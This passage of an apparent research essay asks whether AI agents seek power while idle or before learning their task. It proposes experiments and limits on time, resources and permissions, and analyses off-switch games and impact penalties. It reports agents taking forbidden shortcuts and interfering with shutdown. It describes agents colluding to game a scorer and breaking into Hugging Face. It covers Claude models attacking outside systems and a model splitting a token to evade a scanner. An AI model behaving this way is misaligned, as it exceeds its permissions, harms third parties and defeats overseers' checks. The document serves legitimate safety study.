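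*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most informative study for our question because it changes one feature of a task at a time. It gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of credits for its cloud services. The agent can reduce what the services use and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to finish an analysis before its computer is taken out of service, and the shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown.

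Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. How often agents took it depended strongly on the version:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
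| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

When the shortcut was allowed but did nothing for the task, agents took it in only 1 of 210 runs. An agent that wanted extra credits or access for their own sake would have had no reason to leave them alone. This counts against the idea that these models already have a general habit of taking power, at least one strong enough to show up in short office tasks. It is weaker evidence about agents that are waiting for a task, because most of the scenarios gave no sign that another task would follow.

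One scenario did involve preparing for later work. The agent had to resolve support tickets and could leave approved handover notes for the next shift. The shortcut was to hide private notes for its own future sessions. This task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases, so few agents seem to have secretly prepared for later work.

The timing doesn't fit the idea that agents seek power mainly before they know their task, either. The researchers reviewed the 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent was using the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first. It usually took the shortcut after a setback, when it had known its task for some time. In the cloud-services task, for example, GLM-5.1 made the permitted savings, was still 500 credits short, and took 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, but reported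 it and left the task unfinished.

A setback doesn't have to come first. In the online shop that Song and colleagues used, GPT-4o had to log in before it could start its assigned work. It had been told in the prompt which page listed the passwords, so it was hardly seeking power on its own initiative. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, got the same task and never managed to log in.

The version of empowerment that Song and colleagues measured can miss power that an idle agent has but doesn't use, because it estimates how much the agent's chosen actions affect what happens later. An agent that has a password but always does nothing would score zero, since knowing its action tells us nothing new about the future. Ordinary empowerment would be high for the same agent because it counts what the agent could do. A safer way to find out whether an agent holds on to power during free time would be to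 record which passwords it has and how much money and computing power.

### Agents that get stuck

Two accounts of incidents in 2026 describe agents that had much more time than those in the office tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers the company's limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

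In one case, a user told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions called for participants to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and when a restriction prevented it from publishing, it spent an hour finding a way around the restriction. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

OpenAI attributes such incidents to persistence in pursuing an objective. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. So a system might take more unwanted actions in its tenth hour than in its first without becoming more inclined to seek power.

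In one minor incident, the model noticed that something it had been using was missing, then began exploring other machines and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI could find no good reason for this. The model may have been looking for what was missing or exploring without a goal, but the description is too brief to tell which.

The larger incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automatic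 scorer worked. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that the agents doing this analysis were often unreliable.

The agents on the message board already had their tasks when they first made contact on 8 July. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the runs ended. The agents had tasks throughout, and many were stuck because their tasks turned out to be impossible.

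Agents with many different tasks worked together on ways of cheating that would help all of them. This is strong evidence against the claim that agents seek power only before they know their task, and a good example of instrumental convergence.

A weaker version of the claim fits the incident better. The agents knew their task, but not exactly how it would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy or defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check. If the agents wanted only a passing score and had known this, they could have submitted their answers and stopped.

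In the coding example from the previous section, an agent could raise its chance of success by finding out whether hidden tests counted. The agents in July had a similar reason to investigate, and they had far more time and many more agents around them. Their uncertainty about the reward seems to have led them to seek information, and then access to places where they thought they could find it.

However, telling the agents the truth about the scorer would have removed their reason to continue only because the check wasn't real. If it had been real and OpenAI had described it exactly, an agent with an impossible task would still have had no honest way to pass, and so would still have had a reason to tamper with the scorer. In the office tasks, blocking the official route was enough to make agents take the shortcut much more often. The agents in July faced both an impossible task and an unclear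 scorer, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Training may have made both kinds of agents more likely to look for a way around the rules. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on four games, each with a hidden loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes for reward, though nobody had told them to. A model that learned this in training might look for loopholes whenever it expects to be scored, but we can't infer that it would do so in free time that nobody scores.

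### How much does the prompt decide?

All of these results depend on how researchers word their prompts. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures this dependence with InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025 to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The experiment adds one of two short endings to each prompt, either encouraging or discouraging instrumental behaviour. The share of answers showing such behaviour differed between the two endings by 79 percentage points for an instruction-trained model with 30 billion parameters, and by 35 points for the version without that training.

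Changing the wording also had a large effect in the office tasks. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the version with a blocked official route using the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When reminded of the policy, they took it in four of 18. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle had the same effect.

If a sentence or two can make this much difference, a prompt that leaves an agent free to do what it wants is not neutral. Szeider's prompt called the agent autonomous, told it that it existed in cycles and ended with "Enjoy!" Language models have learned from many stories about machines that wake up and wonder what they are, and the prompt resembles the start of one. The philosophical runs may therefore be better evidence of how models continue such a story than of what they would do while waiting for a delayed file.

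The agents may also have behaved differently because they knew someone was watching. In its first cycle, one of the Opus agents described itself as both "the experiment and the experimenter". In the office tasks, the researchers found only 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs where a model said it might be in a test, and in ten of them it didn't take the shortcut. They point out that a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

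### An experiment on timing

None of these studies varied only the moment an agent learns its task. That experiment would be fairly easy to run, because researchers have already built the kind of simulated workplace it needs.

Suppose copies of the same agent start work in such a workplace, and each has to wait 20 steps before it can work on a task, for some mundane reason such as a queue for a shared computer. During the wait, the agent can request passwords, storage and computing power. One group learns its task at the start of the wait. A second group is told at the start that a task is coming, but learns what it is only at the end. A control group is told at the start that no task will come. The first group has to wait as long as the others because, if it started work immediately, it would have less free time as well as more knowledge.

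A simple example with made-up numbers shows what the theory predicts. There are four equally likely tasks, each requiring a different password. An agent loses 1 point for each password it requests, but having the right one ready avoids a delay that would lose it 10 points. An agent that knows its task requests the one password it needs. An agent that is waiting to learn its task requests all four, because each has a one-in-four chance of saving 10 points. That is an average saving of 2.5 points, more than the 1 point lost by requesting it. An agent that expects no task requests none.

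If each request deducts 3 points instead, the informed agent still requests one password, but the waiting agent requests none. An experiment that used only this penalty would seem to show that knowing the task causes power-seeking. Researchers would therefore need to try several penalties, including very small ones.

Researchers would also need to separate what an agent needs from what it collects beyond that. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, offers a distinction they could adapt. It counts an action as power-seeking if its main aim is to gain control or resources beyond what the agent needs to survive in the short term. An action counts as self-preservation if its aim is to avoid an immediate danger such as starvation. In the workplace, the surplus would be the passwords an agent holds that its task doesn't require. With requests at 1 point each,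 the theory predicts three surplus passwords for the waiting agents and none for the informed ones.

The same experiment could test what agents do with time left over. After finishing its task, each agent would have another 20 steps, during which it would pay a small fee for every password it kept. Half of the agents would know their work was over, and half would expect another task. The theory predicts that agents with no more work will give up all their passwords immediately. Those expecting another task should keep some if that costs less than requesting them again later. If agents with no more work still paid to keep their passwords, that would be evidence that they have a habit of holding on to power, which Turner thinks training might produce.

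The prompts for the different groups should differ only in the sentence about the task. Because small changes in wording can matter so much, the researchers should write that sentence in several ways and check that the result stays the same. They would also need many more runs than Szeider, whose office tasks had 210 runs of each version. If informed agents took surplus passwords in 5% of runs and waiting agents in 10%, the researchers would need about 435 independent runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance.

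Language models might not follow the theory. A model could request no passwords while it waits, even when it would give up almost nothing to get them, because it doesn't plan for tasks that aren't yet in its prompt. Its free time before a task would then be less of a concern than the theory suggests. Or it could request all four passwords in every group, including the group that expects no task. Telling it the task sooner would then do little to reduce how many it requests.

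## Is it safer to tell an agent its task or to keep it uncertain?

The theory predicts that an agent in the timing experiment will request one password if it knows its task and all four if it is still waiting to find out. That seems a good reason to tell agents their tasks as early as possible. But a well-known AI safety proposal recommends keeping agents uncertain about what people want, because that gives them a reason to let people correct them.

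Both ideas rest on the value of information. An agent that may learn something useful keeps its options open, but it also has a reason to keep listening to the people who have that information. The waiting agent might request all four passwords and then give them back as soon as someone objected.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out an action it has in mind at once, without giving the human a say. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

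Suppose the action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If it waits, and the human knows the action's value to her, she will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would lose 0.8 by disabling its off switch.

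Arrow and Fisher's planner likewise left the valley wild because she would soon know more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than taking the action or switching off without it. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Once the robot is certain that the action is worth +2, acting and waiting are both worth 2, so it gains nothing by deferring. Any small advantage to disabling the switch, such as avoiding a delay or the risk that the human presses it by mistake, could then lead the robot to disable it.

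Human mistakes also affect whether an uncertain robot waits. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 1.2 − 2e in our example, so the robot waits as long as e is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good waits only if e is below 0.05. In both cases, the robot defers if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted at once. Refusing to defer can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where we wouldn't want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

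Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants will wait more readily, but it will also be worse at choosing which action to propose. In one set of simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions available.

### Mistakes the agent doesn't know about

The off-switch game is an example of an assistance game, in which a human and a machine both try to maximise the human's reward function but only the human knows what it is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers of such a machine make an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for this approach.)

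In his example, the machine can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only she knows which. A machine that works properly follows her advice. But in one case out of ten, a sign error in the code makes the machine count the −50 as +54. The faulty machine is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says.

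So the human loses 50 in 5% of games. That loss averages 2.5 per game, more than the 2 she can gain at best. Giving her an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it for the same reason it ignores her advice.

Programming the machine to obey every shutdown order helps. The human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. In nine cases out of ten she then earns 1, and in the other she earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route that gives her no chance to order a shutdown, it will take it.

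Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward matches what the machine would have earned by continuing, whether it stays within reach of the switch depends on whether avoiding the switch would slightly raise or lower its total reward.

Carey's faulty machine was uncertain, but not about what its designers had got wrong. Designers could be sure that uncertainty would make a machine accept correction only if they made it uncertain about everything they might have got wrong. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small piece of verified code.

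### An agent that has learned all it can

The robot in the off-switch game can learn what the human wants only by seeing whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, so the robot expects a value of 1.0 from waiting for her. If it could disable the switch, study her until it knew her preferences and then choose, it would expect 1.2. It would therefore disable the switch now, even though it is as uncertain as before, because it expects to become certain later.

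Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI would use advice about colours but would have no reason to follow advice to stop making paperclips.

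Keeping an agent uncertain about its task won't make it defer to people indefinitely. It has a reason to defer only if it can learn something about what people want from their behaviour. But then it will eventually learn all it can from them and act on its best estimate.

A better reply is that the human may not need the off switch once the robot has learned her preferences. In the example, she gets 1.2 from a robot that has learned them correctly and only 1.0 from one that waits for her fallible decision. This is right if the robot's way of learning leads to the correct answer, but people want an off switch mainly in case it doesn't. So uncertainty can make an agent easier to correct while it is learning, but it can't replace the off switch if the agent learns the wrong thing.

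Later work tries to state more exactly what we should require of such an agent. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will, roughly, stop whenever the human would have told it to. One condition is that the agent already knows the human's preferences, and another is that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. The paper warns that such agents can often fail a stricter test, shutdown instructability. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) explains, an agent that passes this test also makes sure that the human orders a shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than good. This is demanding for an agent with free time because there may be nobody watching it, so it would have to tell someone about a harmful plan before carrying it out.

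Another approach makes obedience independent of the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to the assistance game and treats it as an emergency stop, whose value is the same whatever the agent is helping with. If this worked, designers could tell an agent its task without weakening its reason to stop. But the approach would still need to work despite the kind of programming error that Carey describes.

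### Penalising changes in ability

Designers can also be uncertain about the right goal without making the agent uncertain. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider an agent that knows its reward function and designers who suspect they specified it badly. The designers want the agent to remain useful for whatever reward function they later decide is correct. To achieve this, the paper introduces attainable utility preservation, the penalty from the crate experiments, which discourages the agent from changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals.

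For each of these auxiliary goals, let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a in state s and acted optimally afterwards. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, nothing), and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose that after doing nothing, an agent could earn 10 for one auxiliary goal and 6 for another. An action that changes these figures to 7 and 8 has a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5. With λ = 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, this penalty reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 5/16, or about 0.21.

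The penalty counts the gain of 2 as well as the loss of 3. The researchers' off-switch gridworld, where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, shows why gains are included. An ordinary agent disables the switch and goes on to its goal, but an agent with the penalty lets itself shut down, because staying on would let it do far more than if it had done nothing. When the researchers penalised only losses, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on takes away none of its abilities.

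The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 under that goal. But an agent that compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for just one step assumes it could still disable the switch at the next step, so it calculates a penalty of only 1. The version of the agent that made this one-step comparison disabled the switch, while the version that used a model of the world to look several steps ahead did not.

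That version achieved the best outcome in all five of the researchers' gridworlds. In the crate gridworld, it took the longer way round, even though its auxiliary goals were random. It had 30 of these goals by default, but five were enough. But if λ was more than 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left it unable to achieve anything else, so the penalty exceeded the reward.

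### What counts as doing nothing?

The penalty depends on the baseline, the situation with which the agent compares the results of its actions. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop things from changing by themselves. In one gridworld, this led it to block a pallet on its way to a person. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, it has a reason to undo its own successes. In another gridworld, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break.

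Turner and his co-authors avoid both problems by resetting the baseline at every step, so that acting now is compared with doing nothing from now on. Once the agent has saved the vase, its new baseline is a world where the vase is intact.

This creates another problem, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) illustrates with a door. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of what happens if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for walking away. It would receive one for closing the door, because saving the vase would change what it can achieve.

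The paper recommends going back to a baseline in which the agent never acted. But the host of AXRP pointed out to Turner that an agent that cured cancer might then have a reason to kill as many people as the disease would have. Another remedy is to predict, before the agent opens the door, what would happen if it opened it and then did nothing. Turner noted that this would penalize the agent for a broken vase even if it planned to close the door, and might penalize it again for closing it. He had no clean solution to this problem.

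Some environments also have no "do nothing" action. For small closed worlds, where the worst an agent can do is break things or permanently close off options, Turner suggested using a policy that maximises POWER as the baseline. In the gridworld with the crate, this would correctly lead the agent to walk around the crate. He would not use this baseline in the real world, where maximising power would mean acquiring resources on a huge scale. An agent that only did its job would then incur a penalty for departing from the baseline.

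Even in a small world, this baseline fails in a case Turner calls the sushi conveyor. An agent stands beside a conveyor belt, and the sushi on it will fall off the end. The agent gets the same reward whatever it does, so it should leave the sushi alone. But it can do more in a world that still has the sushi, so a policy that maximises POWER would stop the sushi from falling. An agent waiting to learn its task might do the same, in case the task involves sushi. If people wanted to throw the sushi away, the agent would get in their way by keeping its options open, even though doing so looks harmless.

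Turner doesn't think a highly capable agent with this penalty would count as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The penalty discourages manipulation only if the agent is manipulating people to gain power. He also expects competing companies to weaken the penalty to get more out of their systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a more principled way to set λ. Its method adjusts λ while the system is running and gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but the guarantee can cover only outcomes that somebody recognises as undesirable.

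### Whose options?

The penalty measures what the agent can do, but when a robot breaks a vase, we care about what its owner can no longer do. Turner defends this by arguing that the robot's abilities are easier to calculate, because its designers know which actions it can take. And as long as people can redirect the robot, they can use it to achieve whatever it still can.

However, an agent can reduce a person's options without reducing its own. If a robot with a key locks a door behind it, the robot can still get back in, but a person without a key can't. If she can't tell the robot to open the door, the robot's options don't help her.

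Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated how one agent's POWER varies with another's. They put a simulated human and AI in a maze of 31 cells. The human first learned the best behaviour for a randomly chosen goal, without a trained AI around. The researchers then froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI on a random goal unrelated to the human's. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions.

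With short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where the AI had more options. Across all 961 pairs of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The correlation was weaker with far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), at −0.32.

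When the researchers stopped the agents from occupying the same cell, the correlation for short-sighted agents weakened from −0.54 to −0.45, because both agents did worse when they stood next to each other. For far-sighted agents, it strengthened from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI now had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little POWER there.

Harris and Suo conclude that agents with unrelated final goals tend to compete over instrumental ones. But they measured which positions would benefit each agent, not whether the agents competed for them, and their set-up favours conflict. The human can't adapt to the AI. Rewards also depend on where both agents stand, so each time the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards. Most people care much less than that about where a robot is standing. The trap in the corridor is more convincing,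 because it limits where the human can go whatever her goal is.

When the agents share a goal, the AI's options can benefit the human. In the pair's earlier tests on a 3-by-3 grid, a human with the same goals as the AI had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and she was in a corner than when their positions were reversed. As the researchers made the goals less similar, the correlation between the agents' POWER fell, and it turned negative once the correlation between their rewards dropped below about 0.2. An agent that gathers options before it knows its task may therefore be useful or threatening to the people around it, depending on how closely its eventual task matches what they want.

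### When early disclosure helps

In the waiting game, a far-sighted agent earns 2/3 per step on average if it learns its reward function just after its first move, and 3/4 if its designers describe the function correctly before that move. But if they describe an unrelated reward function and the agent believes them completely, it does no better than if it picked a final state at random, and earns 1/2. Telling the agent early is therefore better only if the designers are right more than two-thirds of the time.

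If the agent will still learn its true task after its first move, it can do better by treating the early description as provisional. It could always copy the agent that fully believes the description or the agent that waits, so if it judges the designers' reliability correctly, it does at least as well as either on average.

The stakes matter too. Suppose the description is right 95% of the time, and acting on it is worth 2 if it is right and −50 if it is wrong. An agent that believes the description completely loses 0.6 on average. An agent that first checks with someone who knows the answer gains 1.9.

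Designers can tell an agent its task but leave it unsure how people want it done. This removes a reason to gather options for other tasks while keeping a reason to consult people. Suppose an agent knows which program to repair, so it has no reason to request passwords for other jobs. It may still not know whether it is allowed to replace a file that other people use. If replacing the file is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, as in the off-switch game, the agent has a reason to ask first.

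At night there may be nobody to ask. If the value of the repair falls by 10% for every hour of delay, the agent should wait up to ten hours for an answer, since 1.2 × 0.9^10 is about 0.42, slightly more than the 0.4 it expects from acting at once. If it expects a longer wait, it will replace the file without asking, unless another rule prevents it.

Telling an agent its task early helps most when the task is correct and limited, like repairing one program. The agent has no reason to prepare for other jobs, and little can go wrong if it stops asking questions. If the task is limited but wrong, the agent may do some damage before it finishes, and the more certain it is of the task, the harder it will be to stop.

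Telling an agent an open-ended task, even a correct one, takes away a reason to defer to people but not its reason to gather resources. In the growth model, an agent whose reward was proportional to its output knew its reward function from the start and still accumulated stock until the last period. If the task is also wrong, the agent will have good reason to keep going when people tell it to stop. It would be safer to ask for a fixed amount, such as the 1,000 units in the same model, and have the agent check with someone before it makes more.

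## Which limits on time, resources and optimisation would reduce power-seeking?

Asking an agent for a fixed amount does not limit what it gathers before the request. In the growth model, a stock of one unit doubles every period until the agent converts it into output. Suppose the agent waits 20 periods to learn its task. Because some of the tasks it might receive have no upper limit, it lets the stock grow the whole time. If the task then turns out to require 1,000 units, the agent already has 1,048,576, about a thousand times what it needs. If it had known the task from the start, it would have stopped at 1,024.

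Even a very unlikely task without a ceiling can have this effect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the task will give a reward of 1 for making at least 1,000 units, and a 1% chance that it will give a reward of 1 for every 1,000 units. Letting the stock grow from 1,024 to over a million raises the agent's expected reward by about 10.5, more than ten times the reward for the limited task. But if the agent is sure that no task will need more than 1,000 units, even a tiny penalty for holding extra stock will stop it at 1,024. So people who haven't yet decided what an agent should do can still reduce its stockpiling by telling it how large its task could be.

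If the task turns out to be open-ended, telling the agent early does not reduce how much it acquires. Over 30 periods, it finishes with about a billion units whether it learned its task at the start or after 20 periods. Only a limit on time or resources reduces the total. If its operators end the run after 15 periods, for example, it finishes with 32,768 units.

The growth rate matters too. At 5% per period, 20 idle periods turn one unit into only 2.7. A system that spends the night with no way to earn money or rent computers is much closer to this case than to doubling.

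### Giving the task first

The simplest limit is to leave a system switched off until there is work for it. This removes the waiting time in which an agent that doesn't yet know its task would gather options, and usually causes only a short delay when the work arrives.

If the system has to be on, its operators can reduce its reason to stockpile by making resources easy to get later. In the proposed timing experiment, the waiting agent requests all four passwords because not having the right one would lose it 10 points. If someone could issue passwords so quickly that the delay lost it only 3 points, each password requested in advance would save the agent 0.75 points on average. Each request would still lose it 1 point, so the agent would request none.

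Neither measure helps with an agent that goes wrong while it has a task. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models had their tasks from the start, and Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued any goal beyond those tasks. In some cases the models tried to stop. None of the prompts stated which systems they were allowed to attack.

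Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over descriptions such as "You do not have internet access". The prompts in the incidents contained such a description, which was false because a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

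Clearer limits helped with Claude Opus 4.7. It went ahead with an attack much less often when researchers replayed parts of an incident and added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 was given a different kind of clue, that it was not in a simulation. It kept attacking when the researchers made this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also asks testers to check that a task is possible before assigning it, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. That fits the results of the office tasks, where blocking the official route made agents take the shortcut far more often.

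### Ending the run

Operators can also end a run and take back the agent's passwords and money as soon as the task is complete. The agent in the growth model would then have no time to protect or use its 1,000 units.

Someone other than the agent has to decide when the task is complete, because otherwise the agent can put off finishing. The agent that slightly valued its own stock did this by waiting until the last period to convert it. A rule that ends the run on completion also fails if the task is impossible, since the agent never finishes, so it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

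An agent should therefore have a way to stop without finishing its task. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Giving agents an approved way to report an obstacle reduced shortcuts in the office tasks, and it could also give them a way to stop.

A deadline ends the run whether or not the agent has finished. In the growth model, each period removed from an open-ended run halves the final stock. But a run of nine periods is too short for the limited task, since the stock reaches only 512. The operators have to know roughly how long the work should take and start the clock when they switch the system on. If they start it when the task arrives, the deadline doesn't limit the idle time.

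A deadline also gives some agents a reason to evade it. One more period would raise the value of the open-ended agent's plan by 80%, so it would gain by delaying its shutdown or leaving a copy of itself running elsewhere. The agent with the limited task has no such reason, because it finishes long before the deadline.

### Limiting what the agent can hold

A cap on resources works no matter what the agent's task is or when the agent learns it. If no agent can hold more than 1,024 units, the idle agent, the agent with the limited task and the agent with the open-ended task all end up with 1,024. To set the cap, the operators need to know how much the work requires, which is hard before they have decided what the work is. They can start with a low cap and raise it once they have decided.

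The open-ended agent again has the strongest reason to evade the cap. Without it, that agent could finish with about a million times as much, whereas the agent with the limited task would gain nothing. Agents can also pool their resources, so a cap of 1,000 units each still allows a thousand agents to have a million between them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that they could cooperate in large numbers.

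For current AI systems, what they are permitted to do probably matters more than the amount of time or resources they get. Anthropic advises running cybersecurity tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the keys to that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that contain its models.

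Permissions fail when someone configures them badly or when the agent finds a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now recommends that before the real test, testers tell the model to try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, and to stop and report if it succeeds.

Permissions should also expire when the task ends. Otherwise, an agent that expects more work can keep them without asking again, and an agent with a habit of holding on to power can keep them for no reason.

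### Reviewing steps and whole runs

Another common proposal is to have a person approve any step that can't be undone. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to a real company, and a reviewer might have prevented that.

But gathering resources is often reversible. In the growth model, the agent can undo a doubling but not the conversion of its stock, so a reviewer who looked only at irreversible steps would see no requests during the 20 idle periods. The first request would come when the agent already had a million units. This kind of review mainly affects how an agent spends power, and will usually miss the agent accumulating it.

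The reviewer could also ask to approve each doubling, but each request would look much like the one before, and 20 approvals would still produce a million units. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to compare the total with what the agent could plausibly need.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its long-running model. Many of its controls judged one action at a time, and the model learned to work around them. In one case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password, and blocked the attempt. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner never received the whole token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

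OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines each whole run. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

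This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the replays came from problems OpenAI already knew about and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour.

Anthropic built a monitor that can act sooner. When it detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests based on the incidents, the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Reading an agent's explanations can help a monitor catch plans that the agent's actions don't reveal, but a false explanation can also keep it from raising an alarm.

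### Agents that settle for less

The limits so far don't change how the agent chooses a plan. Designers could instead build a satisficer, which picks at random from the plans whose expected value is above some threshold, rather than looking for the best one.

Turner argues that satisficing does not remove the tendency to seek power. Suppose that the final states of the waiting game give rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in some order, and that a satisficer accepts anything above 0.4. In four of the six orders, candy is good enough, and the satisficer chooses it half the time. In the other two, it never chooses candy. Across all six orders, it waits two-thirds of the time, as often as an agent that always picks the best state. Changing the threshold makes no difference as long as at least one state is good enough.

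In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for satisficers. The result depends on the agent choosing an outcome and then doing what is needed to reach it. In Turner's Pac-Man example, a player who presses buttons at random soon gets eaten, but a player who picks a final state at random usually has to survive the first level to reach it.

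Satisficing can make things worse. In the growth model, any plan that converts the stock between periods 10 and 30 produces at least 1,000 units. A satisficer that picks at random from these 21 plans has an 11 in 21 chance of ending up with over a million units. The agent that maximises the limited reward stops at 1,024, because waiting would reduce its reward. A modest goal is therefore safer when the agent has a reason to be quick or economical than when it is indifferent to how it achieves the goal.

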